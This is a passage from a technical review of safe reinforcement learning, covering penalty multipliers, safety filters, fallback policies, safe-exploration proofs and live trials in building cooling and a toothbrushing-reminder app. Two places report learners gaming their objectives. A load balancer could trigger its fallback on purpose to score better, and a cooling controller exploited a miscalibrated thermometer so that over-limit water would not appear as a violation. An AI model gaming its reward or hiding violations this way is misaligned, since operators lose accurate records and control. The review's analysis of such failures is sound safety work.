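Above the limit, $f$ acts as an ordinary penalty. Below it, $f$ is negative, so the learner earns a small bonus for staying clear of the limit. The bonus levels off at $\alpha$, so the learner has little incentive to keep lowering cost once it is well below the limit. With $\alpha = 0.5$, that incentive is 37% of its full strength half a unit below the limit and 2% two units below.

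The smooth transition removes the sudden change at the boundary that can make training unstable, but the weight does not adjust itself. Hazra and colleagues' proof that the method solves the constrained problem requires a weight at least as large as the optimal multiplier, which is the number the automatic rules are meant to find. The designer also has to choose $\alpha$. In their tests on two running robots, a value of 0.5 kept the cost within the limit at a reasonable reward, while 0.1 gave a higher reward but often exceeded the limit.

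Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, published in November, keep an adjustable multiplier but calculate it afresh from each batch of runs. Two averages go into the calculation: the plain average cost $c$, and a second average $m$ that gives more weight to runs with a high return after the penalty. Between zero and a maximum, the multiplier satisfies

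$$\lambda = \beta\,(c + m - d),$$

where $\beta$ is a setting. Since $m$ depends on $\lambda$, the algorithm finds the answer by a quick numerical search, with no step size. If every run costs the same, $m$ equals $c$ and the penalty starts at half the limit. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a limit of 25, a cost of 20 then gives $\lambda = 1.5$, where the standard rule would be lowering the penalty. If the most rewarding runs are also the most costly, $m$ is higher and the penalty starts earlier still, which makes sense because those are the runs the learner is about to imitate.

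The share of training updates with an average cost above the limit fell from 38.7% with the standard rule to 6.7% on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, with almost the same final return. On the two-legged Walker2d, it fell from 41.7% to 13.0%. Starting early explains only part of this drop, because a variant that always used half the limit as its threshold still broke the limit in 24.8% of updates on Ant. The multiplier $\lambda$ also changed about ten times as much per update as under the standard rule, so a smooth $\lambda$ is a poor sign of safe training.

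On a swimming robot, 27% of the method's updates still exceeded the limit. The theorem that it reaches the exact optimum requires a $\beta$ calculated from the optimal multiplier, so in practice the designer picks $\beta$ by experiment.

### Estimating the drift

The cost of a learning system changes for reasons other than the penalty. The policy discovers new ways to earn reward, and every measurement contains noise. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, January 2026) applies active disturbance rejection, a control engineering technique. It treats all these influences as one unknown disturbance, estimates it from recent costs, and sets $\lambda$ to counteract it. The method also replaces the fixed limit with a target that starts at the current cost and tightens gradually to that limit. If the cost is initially steady at 60,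 a limit of 25 and a tightening speed of 0.1 per update give a target of about 51 after 10 updates and 26 after 50.

With PPO, a standard learning algorithm, a simulated car that had to push a box exceeded its cost limit in 42% of training, compared with 68% under the standard rule and 62% under PID control. In a racing-car task, the figure was 47%, compared with 81% under the standard rule and 72% under PID control. These are clear improvements, but a system that breaks its limit nearly half the time is not safe to train on real equipment. With two other learning algorithms, the racing car's violation rate was only three or four percentage points lower than under the standard rule.

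Removing the gradual target increased violations more than removing the adaptive part of the disturbance estimate. In one set of racing-car runs with PPO, the violation rate rose from 33% to 65% without the target and to 54% without the adaptation. Starting with a looser target therefore reduced violations overall, apparently because enforcing the constraint abruptly sets off the oscillations. The paper presents the method as a way to avoid the trial and error of PID tuning, and the method does calculate one of its settings automatically. But another setting still has a large effect. Changing it from 1 to 0.01 cut the violation rate from 70% to 20%.

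### A multiplier for every state

A single multiplier applies the same penalty in every state. In the cooling example, a $\lambda$ that is right on average may be too strict on a mild night and too lenient in a heatwave. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, May 2026) studies limits that apply in every state. The learner then needs a separate multiplier for each state, and since there are infinitely many states, a neural network has to supply the multipliers.

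Networks that set a multiplier for each state oscillate even more than a single multiplier does. When the algorithm raises the multiplier for a state next to an obstacle, the network also raises it for safe states nearby. As the policy changes, the learner stops visiting some dangerous states, and the network can lose the high multipliers it had learned for them.

The paper makes two changes. It adds a penalty on the square of the violation, which takes effect immediately, while the multipliers are still catching up. It also stops nudging the network's parameters in the direction of the violation. Instead, it calculates a target for each state,

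$$\lambda_{\text{target}}(s) = \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda(s) + \rho\, F(s)\bigr),$$

and trains the network to match it. Here $F(s)$ measures the future violations expected from state $s$, and $\rho$ is the weight of the squared penalty, which grows by 1% at a time while violations remain too large.

On eight *Safety-Gymnasium* tasks, this method had the best overall balance of return and cost among those tested, and its training curves fluctuated much less than those of an earlier multiplier network. The learned multipliers around an obstacle rose as the robot moved faster, which makes physical sense because a faster robot needs more room to brake. An operator could map the multipliers to see which areas the system treats as risky, which a single $\lambda$ cannot show.

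The proof that the multipliers converge assumes that some policy can meet the limit everywhere and that the problem has a mathematically convenient form, which real tasks rarely have. In a state with no safe action left, the multiplier's target rises with every update. The experiments avoided the strictest version of the limit by allowing a small tolerance.

### Adjusting the penalty after training

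All these rules change $\lambda$ while the policy is changing. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, instead adjust it during use, with the network's weights frozen. Their system adapts to a new task using the record of its earlier attempts. A second output of the network predicts the immediate cost $\hat{c}$ of each action, and the system makes costly actions less likely by multiplying each action's probability by $e^{-\lambda \hat{c}}$ and rescaling. If two actions were equally likely and one has a predicted cost one unit higher, $\lambda = 2$ cuts the costlier action's probability from 50% to 12%. After each attempt, the standard rule raises or lowers $\lambda$ according to the actual cost.

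Compared with the same system without the multiplier, this lowered the average cost in all five simulated environments and the final return in four. An operator could change the budget without retraining. But $\lambda$ starts at zero with every new deployment, so the first attempt has no extra protection. Kwon and colleagues also give no guarantee that later attempts will stay within the budget. The system predicts only the cost of the next step. In the basement, it would rate switching off the chiller as harmless, because the room takes several intervals to overheat.

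## Can unsafe actions be blocked while the system is still learning?

A penalty changes an action's score but doesn't stop the learner from taking the action, even if the penalty is adjusted automatically. A *safety filter* checks each proposed action before it runs and replaces any it predicts to be unsafe. Most methods start with a small region the designer believes is safe, let the learner explore only inside it, and enlarge the region as data come in.

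Suppose that with the chiller on setting 4 and 20°C outdoors, the server room never gets hotter than 29°C, three degrees below its limit. The designer also knows that each extra degree outdoors adds at most half a degree indoors, so setting 4 must be safe up to 26°C outdoors. On the first 26-degree day the controller tries it, and the room peaks at 30°C, two degrees below the predicted worst case. Applying the same rule to the new reading allows setting 4 up to 30°C outdoors, so the controller has widened the range in which it can use the setting while only trying it at temperatures already known to be safe.

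Yang and colleagues describe this process in terms of a *feasible zone*, a set of state-action pairs from which some policy can keep the system within its limits forever. Their model lists every next state that might follow each action, and a pair belongs to the zone only if all of those states are safe to continue from. More data shorten the lists, which enlarges the zone and lets the system collect more data. The process stops when neither the lists nor the zone can improve. The final zone may be smaller than the truly safe one, because some uncertainty can remain about what lies beyond its edge. It will probably also miss safe regions that the learner can reach only by crossing an unsafe one.

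### Making the smallest safe correction

One of the simplest filters comes from Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), who had data-centre cooling in mind as one application. In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, they add a *safety layer* between the policy and the equipment. Before the policy starts learning, a small neural network learns from recorded data how actions change a monitored quantity $c$, such as a temperature, over one time step:

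$$c(s') \approx c(s) + g(s)^\top a.$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $g(s)$ is the effect of each unit of action in state $s$. The prediction is linear in the action, but its slope can differ from state to state.

At every step, the layer then finds the action closest to the policy's proposal $\mu(s)$ that keeps the prediction at or below the limit $C$:

$$\min_a \; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert a - \mu(s)\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad c(s) + g(s)^\top a \le C.$$

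Because the model is linear, a formula gives the answer directly:

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\; \frac{g^\top \mu + c - C}{g^\top g}\right), \qquad a^* = \mu - \lambda g.$$

Suppose a room is at 24°C with a limit of 25°C. The action is how many notches to turn the chiller down, and each notch warms the room by 0.5°C. The policy outputs 3, which would bring the room to 25.5°C. The formula gives $\lambda = (1.5 + 24 - 25)/0.25 = 2$, so the corrected action is $3 - 2 \times 0.5 = 2$, and the predicted temperature is exactly 25°C. An action of 1.5 would give $\lambda = 0$ and pass unchanged.

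When there are several controls, the layer mainly adjusts those with the largest effect. If a second control adds 0.1 degrees per unit and the policy proposes 3 units of the first and 1 of the second, the layer reduces them to about 1.85 and 0.77. $\lambda$ is again a Lagrange multiplier, but the layer recalculates it at each step, so nobody has to tune it.

The formula assumes that at most one limit matters at a time. If the layer keeps the room cool by running a compressor beyond the compressor's limit, the formula can't enforce both limits at once. Dalal and colleagues suggest merging such limits into one quantity, for example the distance to the nearer of two walls.

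They tested the layer on four simulated tasks in which a ball or a spaceship had to reach a target without crossing a boundary. In ten runs of each task, the learner with the layer never violated a limit. They also tried replacing the layer with a penalty for entering a strip near the boundary, and tested six strip widths. At every width, a significant share of episodes still ended in a violation, and the best width differed from task to task. The layer also made learning faster. In the spaceship tasks, where a violation ended the episode, only the learner with the layer found a good policy, probably because it had more time to find the target.

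The count of zero violations excludes any that occurred during data collection, which consisted of 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, each ending early if the system crossed a boundary. A building's operator could use existing logs instead, but logs of cautious operation may not contain enough variety. When the researchers collected data by repeating a single random action throughout each episode, the network's predictions became more accurate but the safety layer worked less well.

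The method relies on smooth physics and on actions whose effects appear within a few steps. If each notch actually adds 0.6 degrees, the corrected action takes the room to 25.2°C. If heat keeps building for an hour after the action, the correction comes too late. Dalal and colleagues therefore left a margin by starting corrections to the ball a tenth of the way in from the walls. They do not prove that the layer will keep a real system within its limits.

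### Handing over to a trusted policy

When correcting a single action isn't enough, the filter can hand control to a simpler policy until the danger has passed. Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues proposed this in 2019 in *Towards Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in Computer Systems*. Their simulated load balancer sends each request to one of ten servers and chooses how long to wait before sending a copy to another. Copies help when one server is slow, but they overload the servers at busy times. Without the simpler policy to fall back on, the queues began to grow without bound within the first 1% of the experiment.

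With protection, a fallback policy takes over as soon as any queue reaches 100 requests. It sends each new request to the shortest queue, makes no copies, and stays in control until every queue is empty. The learner minimises

$$\sum_i (t_i - t_{i-1})\,\bigl(M_i + \beta F_i\bigr),$$

where $t_i - t_{i-1}$ is the time between decisions, $M_i$ is the number of unfinished requests, and $F_i$ is 1 while the fallback is active and 0 otherwise. The researchers set the charge $\beta$ to 500, so a second under the fallback costs as much as a second with 500 more requests waiting.

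If the penalty for triggering the fallback is too small, the learner learns to trigger it. Suppose an untrained policy averages 300 unfinished requests and the fallback averages 80. With a penalty below 220, the learner scores better by quickly filling a queue so that the fallback takes over. Mao and colleagues include the penalty because a learner that relies on the fallback may never develop a good policy of its own.

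Too large a penalty makes the learner overly cautious. Suppose a policy averages 60 unfinished requests and needs the fallback 1% of the time. A penalty of $\beta = 500$ raises its average total to 65. A penalty of $\beta = 5{,}000$ raises it to 110, which is worse than a slower policy that averages 100 and never needs the fallback. Mao and colleagues proved that even an infinite penalty leaves the best policy unchanged if that policy never triggers the fallback. Their own test doesn't strictly meet this condition, because requests arrive at random and a burst has a tiny chance of filling a queue under any policy.

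The researchers changed the workload abruptly three times during training. The longest queue stayed below 300 requests and response times below 100 milliseconds. Once the learner had adapted, its response times were 9.8% lower than those of the best fixed rule on one workload and 11.5% lower on another.

The method needs a fallback that can recover from any situation the learner creates. Sending requests to the shortest queue works only while the total load is below the servers' capacity. Mao and colleagues note that self-driving cars have no fallback guaranteed to be safe. In the basement, the old thermostat would work as the fallback if it takes over while the chiller can still cool the room in time.

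### Growing the safe region with a statistical model

Unlike the fixed threshold of 100 requests, a safety boundary based on a statistical model can move as the data improve. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) defines a state as safe if the system can return from it to a resting point. The method starts with a rough physical model and a policy that works near that point. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives both a prediction and its uncertainty, then learns the physical model's errors.

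The guarantee depends on the model being *well calibrated*. If $f$ is the true result of taking action $u$ in state $x$, $\mu$ is the prediction and $\sigma$ its uncertainty, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\lVert f(x,u) - \mu(x,u)\rVert \le \beta\,\sigma(x,u) \quad \text{for all states and actions, throughout learning.}$$

The algorithm checks whether a state is safe using a *Lyapunov function*, which works like the height of a marble in a bowl. If every step from every point below some rim takes the marble lower, the marble never crosses the rim and eventually settles at the bottom. Because the true next step is uncertain, the algorithm adds $\beta$ times the uncertainty to the predicted next height and checks that the total is below the current height. For example, if the current height is 4, the predicted next height is 3.2, $\beta = 2$ and the uncertainty is 0.5, the marble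 could rise to 4.2, so the check fails. If nearby measurements reduce the uncertainty to 0.3, the greatest plausible height is 3.8 and the check succeeds.

The algorithm runs this check on a grid of states, with a margin for the gaps between them, and finds the highest rim below which every state passes the check. It then takes a measurement where the model is least certain, choosing only among actions that keep the system below the rim. Berkenkamp and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the system never leaves the region below the rim. In the idealised version of the algorithm, this region also grows to include everything that a learner with almost perfect knowledge of its interior could certify as safe.

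A practical version of the method was tested on a simulated pendulum that a weak motor has to balance upright. The starting model assumed too small a mass and no friction. The safe region grew over 50 measurements, and the pendulum never fell.

Besides calibration, the proof requires smooth dynamics with a known bound on how fast they change, a suitable Lyapunov function, and a starting policy that is safe near the resting point. In the experiment, the researchers relaxed the calibration by setting $\beta$ to 2, because the theoretical value was so cautious that it slowed learning. If the errors follow a bell curve, this covers about 95% of cases at any one state, which is much weaker than covering all states at once. The grid is also hard to extend to systems with more quantities. With 100 points per quantity, a pendulum's angle and speed need 10,000 points, but six quantities need a trillion.

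*Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2019) describes a controller that plans several steps ahead and calculates how far the whole path could stray from the prediction. Each plan must end in a safe set, so that a safe action is still available at the next step.

Gaussian processes also become slow as data accumulate, since twice as many measurements take about eight times as long to process. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, replace them with a weighted average of nearby measurements. A new measurement affects only the cells of a map within a fixed distance, so an update takes the same time however much data the learner has. The method certifies a new cell $s$ if some cell $s'$ that it has already certified satisfies

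$$\ell(s') - L\,\lVert s - s'\rVert \ge h,$$

where $\ell(s')$ is the lowest plausible safety value at $s'$, $L$ is the fastest rate at which safety can change with distance, and $h$ is the minimum acceptable value. The learner must also be able to reach the new cell safely and return from it.

In a simulation on a 40-by-40 map of real Martian terrain, where slopes above 29 degrees were unsafe, Murali and colleagues' method explored with 0.79 seconds of computing and caused no violations. An earlier method based on Gaussian processes took 10.73 seconds and caused one. The paper also reports 1,979 certified states for the new method and 674 for the earlier one. The map has only 1,600 cells, so these figures must count something else, perhaps cell-action pairs. The earlier method also ran with a rule that stops its expansion early, which makes the gap look larger. Murali and colleagues acknowledge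 that their method needs more measurements, which could outweigh its advantages when each measurement requires driving a real rover.

The guarantee assumes a safe starting area, exact knowledge of where each move leads, and a known value of $L$. If the true terrain changes faster than $L$ allows, as at a cliff edge, the method can certify an unsafe cell. A cautious value also limits exploration. The safety value here is minus the tangent of the slope, and with the paper's settings, even unlimited data leave an error margin of 0.08 around each estimate. The 29-degree limit has a tangent of 0.554, and subtracting the margin leaves 0.474, or about 25 degrees. The rover can therefore never certify a new cell from one whose estimated slope is steeper than about 25 degrees, however many measurements it takes there.

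### Learning on a real race car

Two methods published in 2026 by overlapping teams at ETH Zurich learned on a real remote-controlled race car rather than only in simulation. The car had to reach a goal behind obstacles made of tyres and received a new command 60 times a second.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) starts with a cautious policy trained in a simulator or on recorded data. During each drive, the paper's algorithm, SOOPER, adds the cost so far to the predicted cost of taking the proposed action and then following the cautious policy. The prediction includes a margin for uncertainty. If the sum reaches the budget, the cautious policy takes over. Suppose the budget is 25 and the car has already incurred a cost of 12. Ignoring discounting, an action with a predicted cost of 9 can go ahead because the total is 21. An action with a predicted cost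 of 14 would bring the total to 26, so the cautious policy takes over.

With SOOPER, the designer also doesn't have to guess a penalty for takeovers, like the load balancer's 500. The learner practises in a learned model of the car. When the cautious policy takes over, the run ends and the learner receives a low estimate of the return that policy would have gone on to collect. If that estimate is 40, the learner benefits from avoiding the takeover only if it can safely collect more than 40 itself.

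Over five runs on the real car, SOOPER roughly doubled the cautious policy's reward and kept the cost within its limit throughout. It also stayed within the limit on all five simulated tasks that began with a policy trained under slightly wrong physics.

The proof assumes smooth dynamics and a calibrated model, but it depends most on the cautious policy, which must meet the limit in every version of the environment that the designer considers plausible. Its expected future cost from every state must also be no higher than that of the best permitted policy. This is demanding because the learner may hand over control in states that the cautious policy would never have entered by itself.

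*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) draws many possible models of the system and requires the policy to meet the cost limit, with a small margin, in every one. Suppose the limit is 25 and five models predict costs of 8, 11, 14, 19 and 31. The policy fails because the fifth prediction is over the limit, even though the average is 16.6. On a real car, a version that checked only the average prediction had higher costs during training than the full method, which improved on its starting policy and stayed within the limit in three runs.

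Vignola and colleagues' method also requires each trial to pass through at least a set amount of uncertainty. Many other algorithms give the learner a bonus for visiting uncertain states, which the designer has to tune. If the policy with the best predicted return already passes through enough uncertainty, the requirement has no effect. Exploration ends when no safe policy can meet the requirement any longer.

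Their guarantee requires at least one of the sampled models to be close to the truth. For a failure probability of $\delta$, the number of models needed is

$$M \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln\bigl(1 - e^{-n(B^2/2 + \phi)}\bigr)},$$

where $n$ is the number of quantities that describe the state, $B$ bounds how far the truth can depart from the starting model, and $\phi$ grows as the required closeness becomes stricter. With $B = \phi = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, two quantities need 59 models, six need about 24,000 and ten need about 10 million. Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer were enough in practice. The car's observations had 45 dimensions and its models were neural networks, which the theorem doesn't cover, so the hardware result rests on the three runs alone.

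Both proofs guarantee only that the expected total cost stays within a limit. In the sampling method's car test, the cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions, so the car could touch a tyre and still meet any limit above zero. Both methods also learn in separate episodes, so someone has to put the car back at the start each time.

### Does the policy learn anything from the corrections?

A common objection to filters is that they make a system too cautious. Yang and colleagues argue that hand-written limits are usually too restrictive. This is a fair criticism of fixed limits, although Dalal and colleagues' filter helped the learner find better policies on their tasks. Methods that expand their safe region reduce the problem over time, as far as their assumptions allow.

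The other objection is that a policy protected by a filter never learns what is dangerous. In the temperature example, the filter changes proposals of 3, 5 and 9 notches to 2, and they all earn the same reward, so training doesn't teach the policy to prefer 2. If the filter later fails, the policy may well propose 9.

A different team, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), tested this directly in *CBF-RL*. Their filter uses a *control barrier function* $h$, which is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary. For a robot near an obstacle, $h$ can simply be the distance between them. The filter enforces

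$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h,$$

so the robot has to approach more slowly as it gets closer. With $\alpha = 2$ per second, it may approach at 1 metre per second from half a metre away, but only at 0.2 from 10 centimetres. If the policy proposes 1.5 metres per second at half a metre, the filter reduces the speed to 1.

During training, the policy also receives a penalty whenever the filter corrects its action. In this example, the penalty is 0.5 for breaking the speed condition plus about 0.63 for the gap between the proposed and corrected speeds. The navigation task multiplied this sum by 100, while the penalty for a collision was only 1, so most of the penalty came before any collision.

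The researchers trained four versions of a simulated robot and tested them on 1,000 random courses. The robot succeeded if it reached the goal without hitting an obstacle or a wall.

| Protection during training | Success with the filter on | Success with the filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

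The objection is right about training with a filter alone. Once the filter was off, that policy did worse than one trained with no protection. Adding the penalty solved most of the problem, and the policy seems to have learned to act safely almost entirely from the penalty, since the difference between 92.7% and 91.9% could easily be chance. The filter prevented violations during training, made learning faster, and seems to have made the policy more robust. When the researchers added random disturbances to the robot's motion, the policy trained with both the filter and the penalty succeeded 91.7% of the time without its filter, compared with 87.6% for the one trained with the penalty alone.

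They then used the combined method to train a Unitree G1 humanoid robot in simulation. They ran the robot in the real world without a filter, because noisy sensors and limited computing power make a filter hard to run on board. The robot steered around obstacles even when its commands would have led to a collision. It also climbed 30-centimetre stairs, on which a policy trained without the method caught its feet and stumbled. The results show that careful behaviour learned in simulation can carry over to hardware, but the experiment didn't test safe learning on the hardware itself.

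The mathematical guarantee in *CBF-RL* applies to a simplified model of the robot, and only while the filter is running. The designer also has to list the dangers in advance and write a function for each, such as the distance to a cylinder around an obstacle or to the edge of the next stair. Neither the filter nor the penalty responds to a danger missing from the list.

Switching off the filter raised the failure rate in the navigation test from 1.0% to 7.3%, even for the policy trained with both. That increase may be unavoidable for a humanoid robot, but a cooling controller has five minutes to check each action, so its filter can stay on.

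## How have operators of physical and human-facing systems set limits and penalties?

A few teams have let a learning algorithm explore on live systems that people depend on, and have published enough detail to show which limits and penalties they set and why. Three of the clearest cases are controlling the cooling of large buildings, timing toothbrushing reminders and setting bids for online advertisers.

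### Cooling two commercial buildings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes two live trials that DeepMind and Google ran with Trane Technologies, which provides building management systems. One was in several buildings on a university campus, and the other was in a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Each lasted three months.

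The real controller worked much like the imaginary one in the office building. Every five minutes it read 50 measurements and set 12 controls, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps running. Its reward was the negative of the energy used. Comfort and the safety of the equipment were not in the reward at all. The designers wrote them as two sets of constraints:

- **59 constraints on actions**, such as a maximum for a chiller's temperature setting. The controller was never to break these, and software can check them exactly before it sends a command.
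- **24 constraints on sensor readings**, such as a maximum for the temperature of the chilled water. These readings also depend on the weather and the building, so the controller could only predict them. The operators tolerated small violations.

At each step, the controller chose an action as follows:

1. It generated up to about 100,000 combinations of settings that met all the action constraints.
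2. Ten neural networks predicted the energy use of each combination and the worst value that each constrained reading would reach in the next 15 minutes.
3. It discarded every combination for which the average prediction plus one standard deviation, measured across the ten networks, broke a limit.
4. From the rest, it usually took the combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a charge for uncertainty. On 5% of steps it explored, picking at random but favouring combinations with low predicted energy use and high uncertainty.

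Suppose the water must stay at or below 45°F (about 7°C). If the networks predict a peak of 44.6°F with a standard deviation of 0.3°F, the total is 44.9°F and the action passes. If the standard deviation is 0.6°F, the total is 45.2°F and the controller discards the action. This is a thin margin. Even if the spread between the networks matched their true error and the errors followed a bell curve, an action with a total of exactly 45°F would break the limit 16% of the time. The controller also had an incentive to choose actions close to the limit, because letting the water get as warm as allowed saved energy.

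The controller ran the plant on alternate days, so 5% exploration comes to about 14 trials on each day it ran and roughly 650 over three months. Each trial had already passed both sets of constraints.

Luo and colleagues considered penalties for the sensor readings but abandoned them because they struggled to get specific penalty values from the people who ran the buildings. A facility manager can judge whether a situation is acceptable, but has no reason to know how many kilowatt-hours one degree of excess is worth. They also couldn't make the sensor limits absolute, since nobody can guarantee a future temperature, so they settled for a controller that meets the limits whenever its predictions are right.

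The limits weren't easy to write down either. The team drew up the list with Trane and the facility managers, who had never had to state their requirements so exactly. Some constraints contradicted each other, and at times no action passed the checks. The team also compared the controller with the old rule-based system, and several times found the old system taking actions that the new one was not allowed to take. They then relaxed the constraints with Trane's agreement. This supports Ramirez and colleagues' argument that a limit makes changes visible, because Trane could see and discuss each one.

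Some harms develop too slowly for a 15-minute forecast to capture. Chillers should not switch on or off more than once every two hours, so the controller would have needed to predict two hours ahead whether the remaining chillers could handle the load. The designers instead wrote their own rules for how many chillers to run. They also left the order in which chillers start and stop out of the trial, because its effects take weeks to appear.

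The old rule-based system was also the fallback. It took over automatically if the learner broke a constraint by more than a tolerated amount or found no permitted action. Either company could also switch the learner off by hand. The building management system ran its own safety checks and could change a command before it reached the equipment.

To measure the savings, the team compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads, and dropped the first two hours after each handover. The learner used about 9% less energy than the old rules at one site and 13% less at the other. Both met the sensor limits about equally often, but not always, partly because some limits were too tight for any controller. The savings may be larger in a typical building, since Trane had tuned the old rules before the trial. They were smaller in hot weather and at high load, when the plant was already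 near capacity. The trials were too short to test the safeguards one at a time, so nobody knows which of them mattered.

Exploration turned out to be necessary for learning. The team had most of a year of records from the old rules, but those rules hardly varied their settings. Networks trained on the records predicted energy use from the weather and the load, and often made no use of the settings. Their predictions were accurate but useless for choosing settings. The engineers caught this by changing one setting at a time in the model and comparing the predicted effect with what they knew. With a light load, for example, running two chillers should use more energy than running one. They made these checks the main test of whether a new model could go live. Even after the team narrowed down the inputs, the networks learned the effect of some pumps only when trained without the old records,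 on the learner's own data, which was about a tenth the size.

The controller also exploited faulty sensors. At one point the thermometers inside the chillers read 2°F higher than the main thermometer, which was used to define the 45°F limit. The controller set the chillers to 47°F, which brought the main reading to 45°F. This was a good choice if the main thermometer was right, but if the chillers' thermometers were right, the water was 2°F over the limit and the records would have shown no violation.

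DeepMind and Google had previously automated the cooling of Google's own data centres, where demand is steadier and the controller had fewer things to decide. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count that system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because it may only have predicted the results of each action and picked the best. Luo and colleagues describe the core algorithm of their commercial controller as similar to the data-centre one, which is decent evidence that the two were the same kind of system. But the label is debatable for both, because the commercial controller also works this way and counts as reinforcement learning mainly because it retrained every day on the results of its own decisions.

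The two trials don't seem to have led to wide use. In March 2026, the survey still described the evidence for commercial cooling as two live experiments rather than a broad and lasting rollout.

### Deciding when to send a toothbrushing reminder

Oralytics is a phone app for people at risk of dental disease, paired with an electric toothbrush that records each brushing session. Twice a day, an hour before the person usually brushes, a learning algorithm decides whether to send a prompt. One badly timed prompt does almost no harm, but too many lead people to ignore or delete the app.

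The algorithm is a *contextual bandit*, a simple kind of learner that looks only at the immediate result of each action. Its designers chose it because 140 noisy decisions per person are too few to learn long-term effects. But a learner of this kind can't take into account that today's prompt makes next week's less effective. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, therefore put the future harm into the reward as a charge:

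$$R_t = Q_t - C_t.$$

$Q_t$ is the quality of the next brushing session, which is the number of seconds spent brushing minus the number of seconds spent pressing too hard, up to a maximum of 180. The charge $C_t$ is zero if the algorithm sends nothing. If it sends a prompt,

$$C_t = \xi_1\,\mathbb{1}[\bar{B}_t > 111]\,\mathbb{1}[\bar{A}_t > 0.5] + \xi_2\,\mathbb{1}[\bar{A}_t > 0.8].$$

Here $\bar{B}_t$ is the person's average brushing quality over the past week, and $\bar{A}_t$ is the share of recent occasions on which they got a prompt. Both give more weight to recent days. Each $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The first penalty, $\xi_1$, applies to people who already brush well and have had prompts more than about half the time. The second, $\xi_2$, applies to anyone who has had prompts more than about 80% of the time.

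The project's scientists picked the three thresholds. The figure of 111 seconds was the median brushing time in an earlier study, and the other two came from their judgement that good brushers lose patience sooner. They planned to set both weights at 100, which gives these charges:

| Recent brushing quality | Share of recent occasions with a prompt | Charge for another prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 60% | 0 |
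| 115 seconds | 60% | 100 |
| 60 seconds | 85% | 100 |
| 115 seconds | 85% | 200 |

The penalty is measured in seconds of brushing, so its size is easy to judge. A typical session in the later trial scored about 130, so to offset a penalty of 100, a prompt would have to raise the chance that somebody brushes at all by about 75 percentage points. A penalty of 200 is more than any session can score. Penalties this large would almost amount to a ban, but their effect is weaker in practice because the algorithm fits a linear model to the rewards and can't reproduce a sharp threshold. It learns only that prompts become less worthwhile as they accumulate.

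The team chose the weights by simulation. They modelled 13 people from another earlier study and simulated trials with 72 participants, 100 times for each pair of weights. They tried three assumptions about how people react to too many prompts, in which the effect of later prompts fell by 20%, by 50% or to nothing. For each assumption, they measured the average participant's result and the cutoff for the worst-off quarter. Having no penalty gave the worst result in all six comparisons. The best weights differed, with larger penalties working better when people reacted more strongly. The team chose a weight of 100 as a compromise and intended to review it before the launch.

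This is weaker evidence for the penalty than it seems. Nobody in the earlier studies had received prompts, so the researchers had to assume both how much a prompt helps and how quickly people tire of it. The simulated people also tired of prompts at exactly the thresholds built into the penalty, so the penalty was likely to do well in the simulation.

#### Why the algorithm had to keep exploring

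In health studies, designers usually set a minimum amount of exploration. The Oralytics simulations kept the chance of sending a prompt between 10% and 90%. The algorithm for MiWaves, an app meant to reduce cannabis use, keeps it between 20% and 80% (*reBandit*, 2024). Over 140 decisions, limits of 20% and 80% would give each person an average of at least 28 prompts and at least 28 occasions without one, even if the algorithm's estimates strongly favored one option.

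A minimum probability for each action keeps the learner from getting stuck in an early mistake, as *Personalized HeartSteps* (2019) explains for an app that encourages walking. It also helps researchers estimate, after a study, how a different policy would have done. A common method is to divide each result by the probability of the action that produced it, so that rare actions count for more. With a minimum of 20%, no result counts more than five times. If the algorithm sent some prompts with a probability of 1%, each of those results would count a hundred times, and a handful of them could determine the estimate.

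#### What happened in the trial

*Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024) describes a pilot with 10 people in spring 2023. The main trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024. It enrolled 79 patients from dental clinics in Los Angeles for 70 days each, as Trella, Zhang and colleagues report in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (2024). A storage error spoiled seven patients' data. The algorithm updated its model every Sunday, using pooled data from all patients.

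Because the team had registered the trial in advance, they couldn't repair the algorithm as they went along without making the study hard to replicate. They therefore wrote three fallbacks beforehand:

- If a phone could not fetch new instructions, it followed the last ones it had. Each morning the system sent out a schedule for the next 70 days, so there was always something to follow.
- If the system could not build a schedule, it decided each prompt by a coin toss.
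- If data arrived damaged or not at all, the system kept them out of the weekly update.

All three were used. The system logged faults on 14 days of the trial. The largest faults took the whole service down for two days in November and two in January. They affected 23 or 24 people each time, who relied on the old schedules until service resumed.

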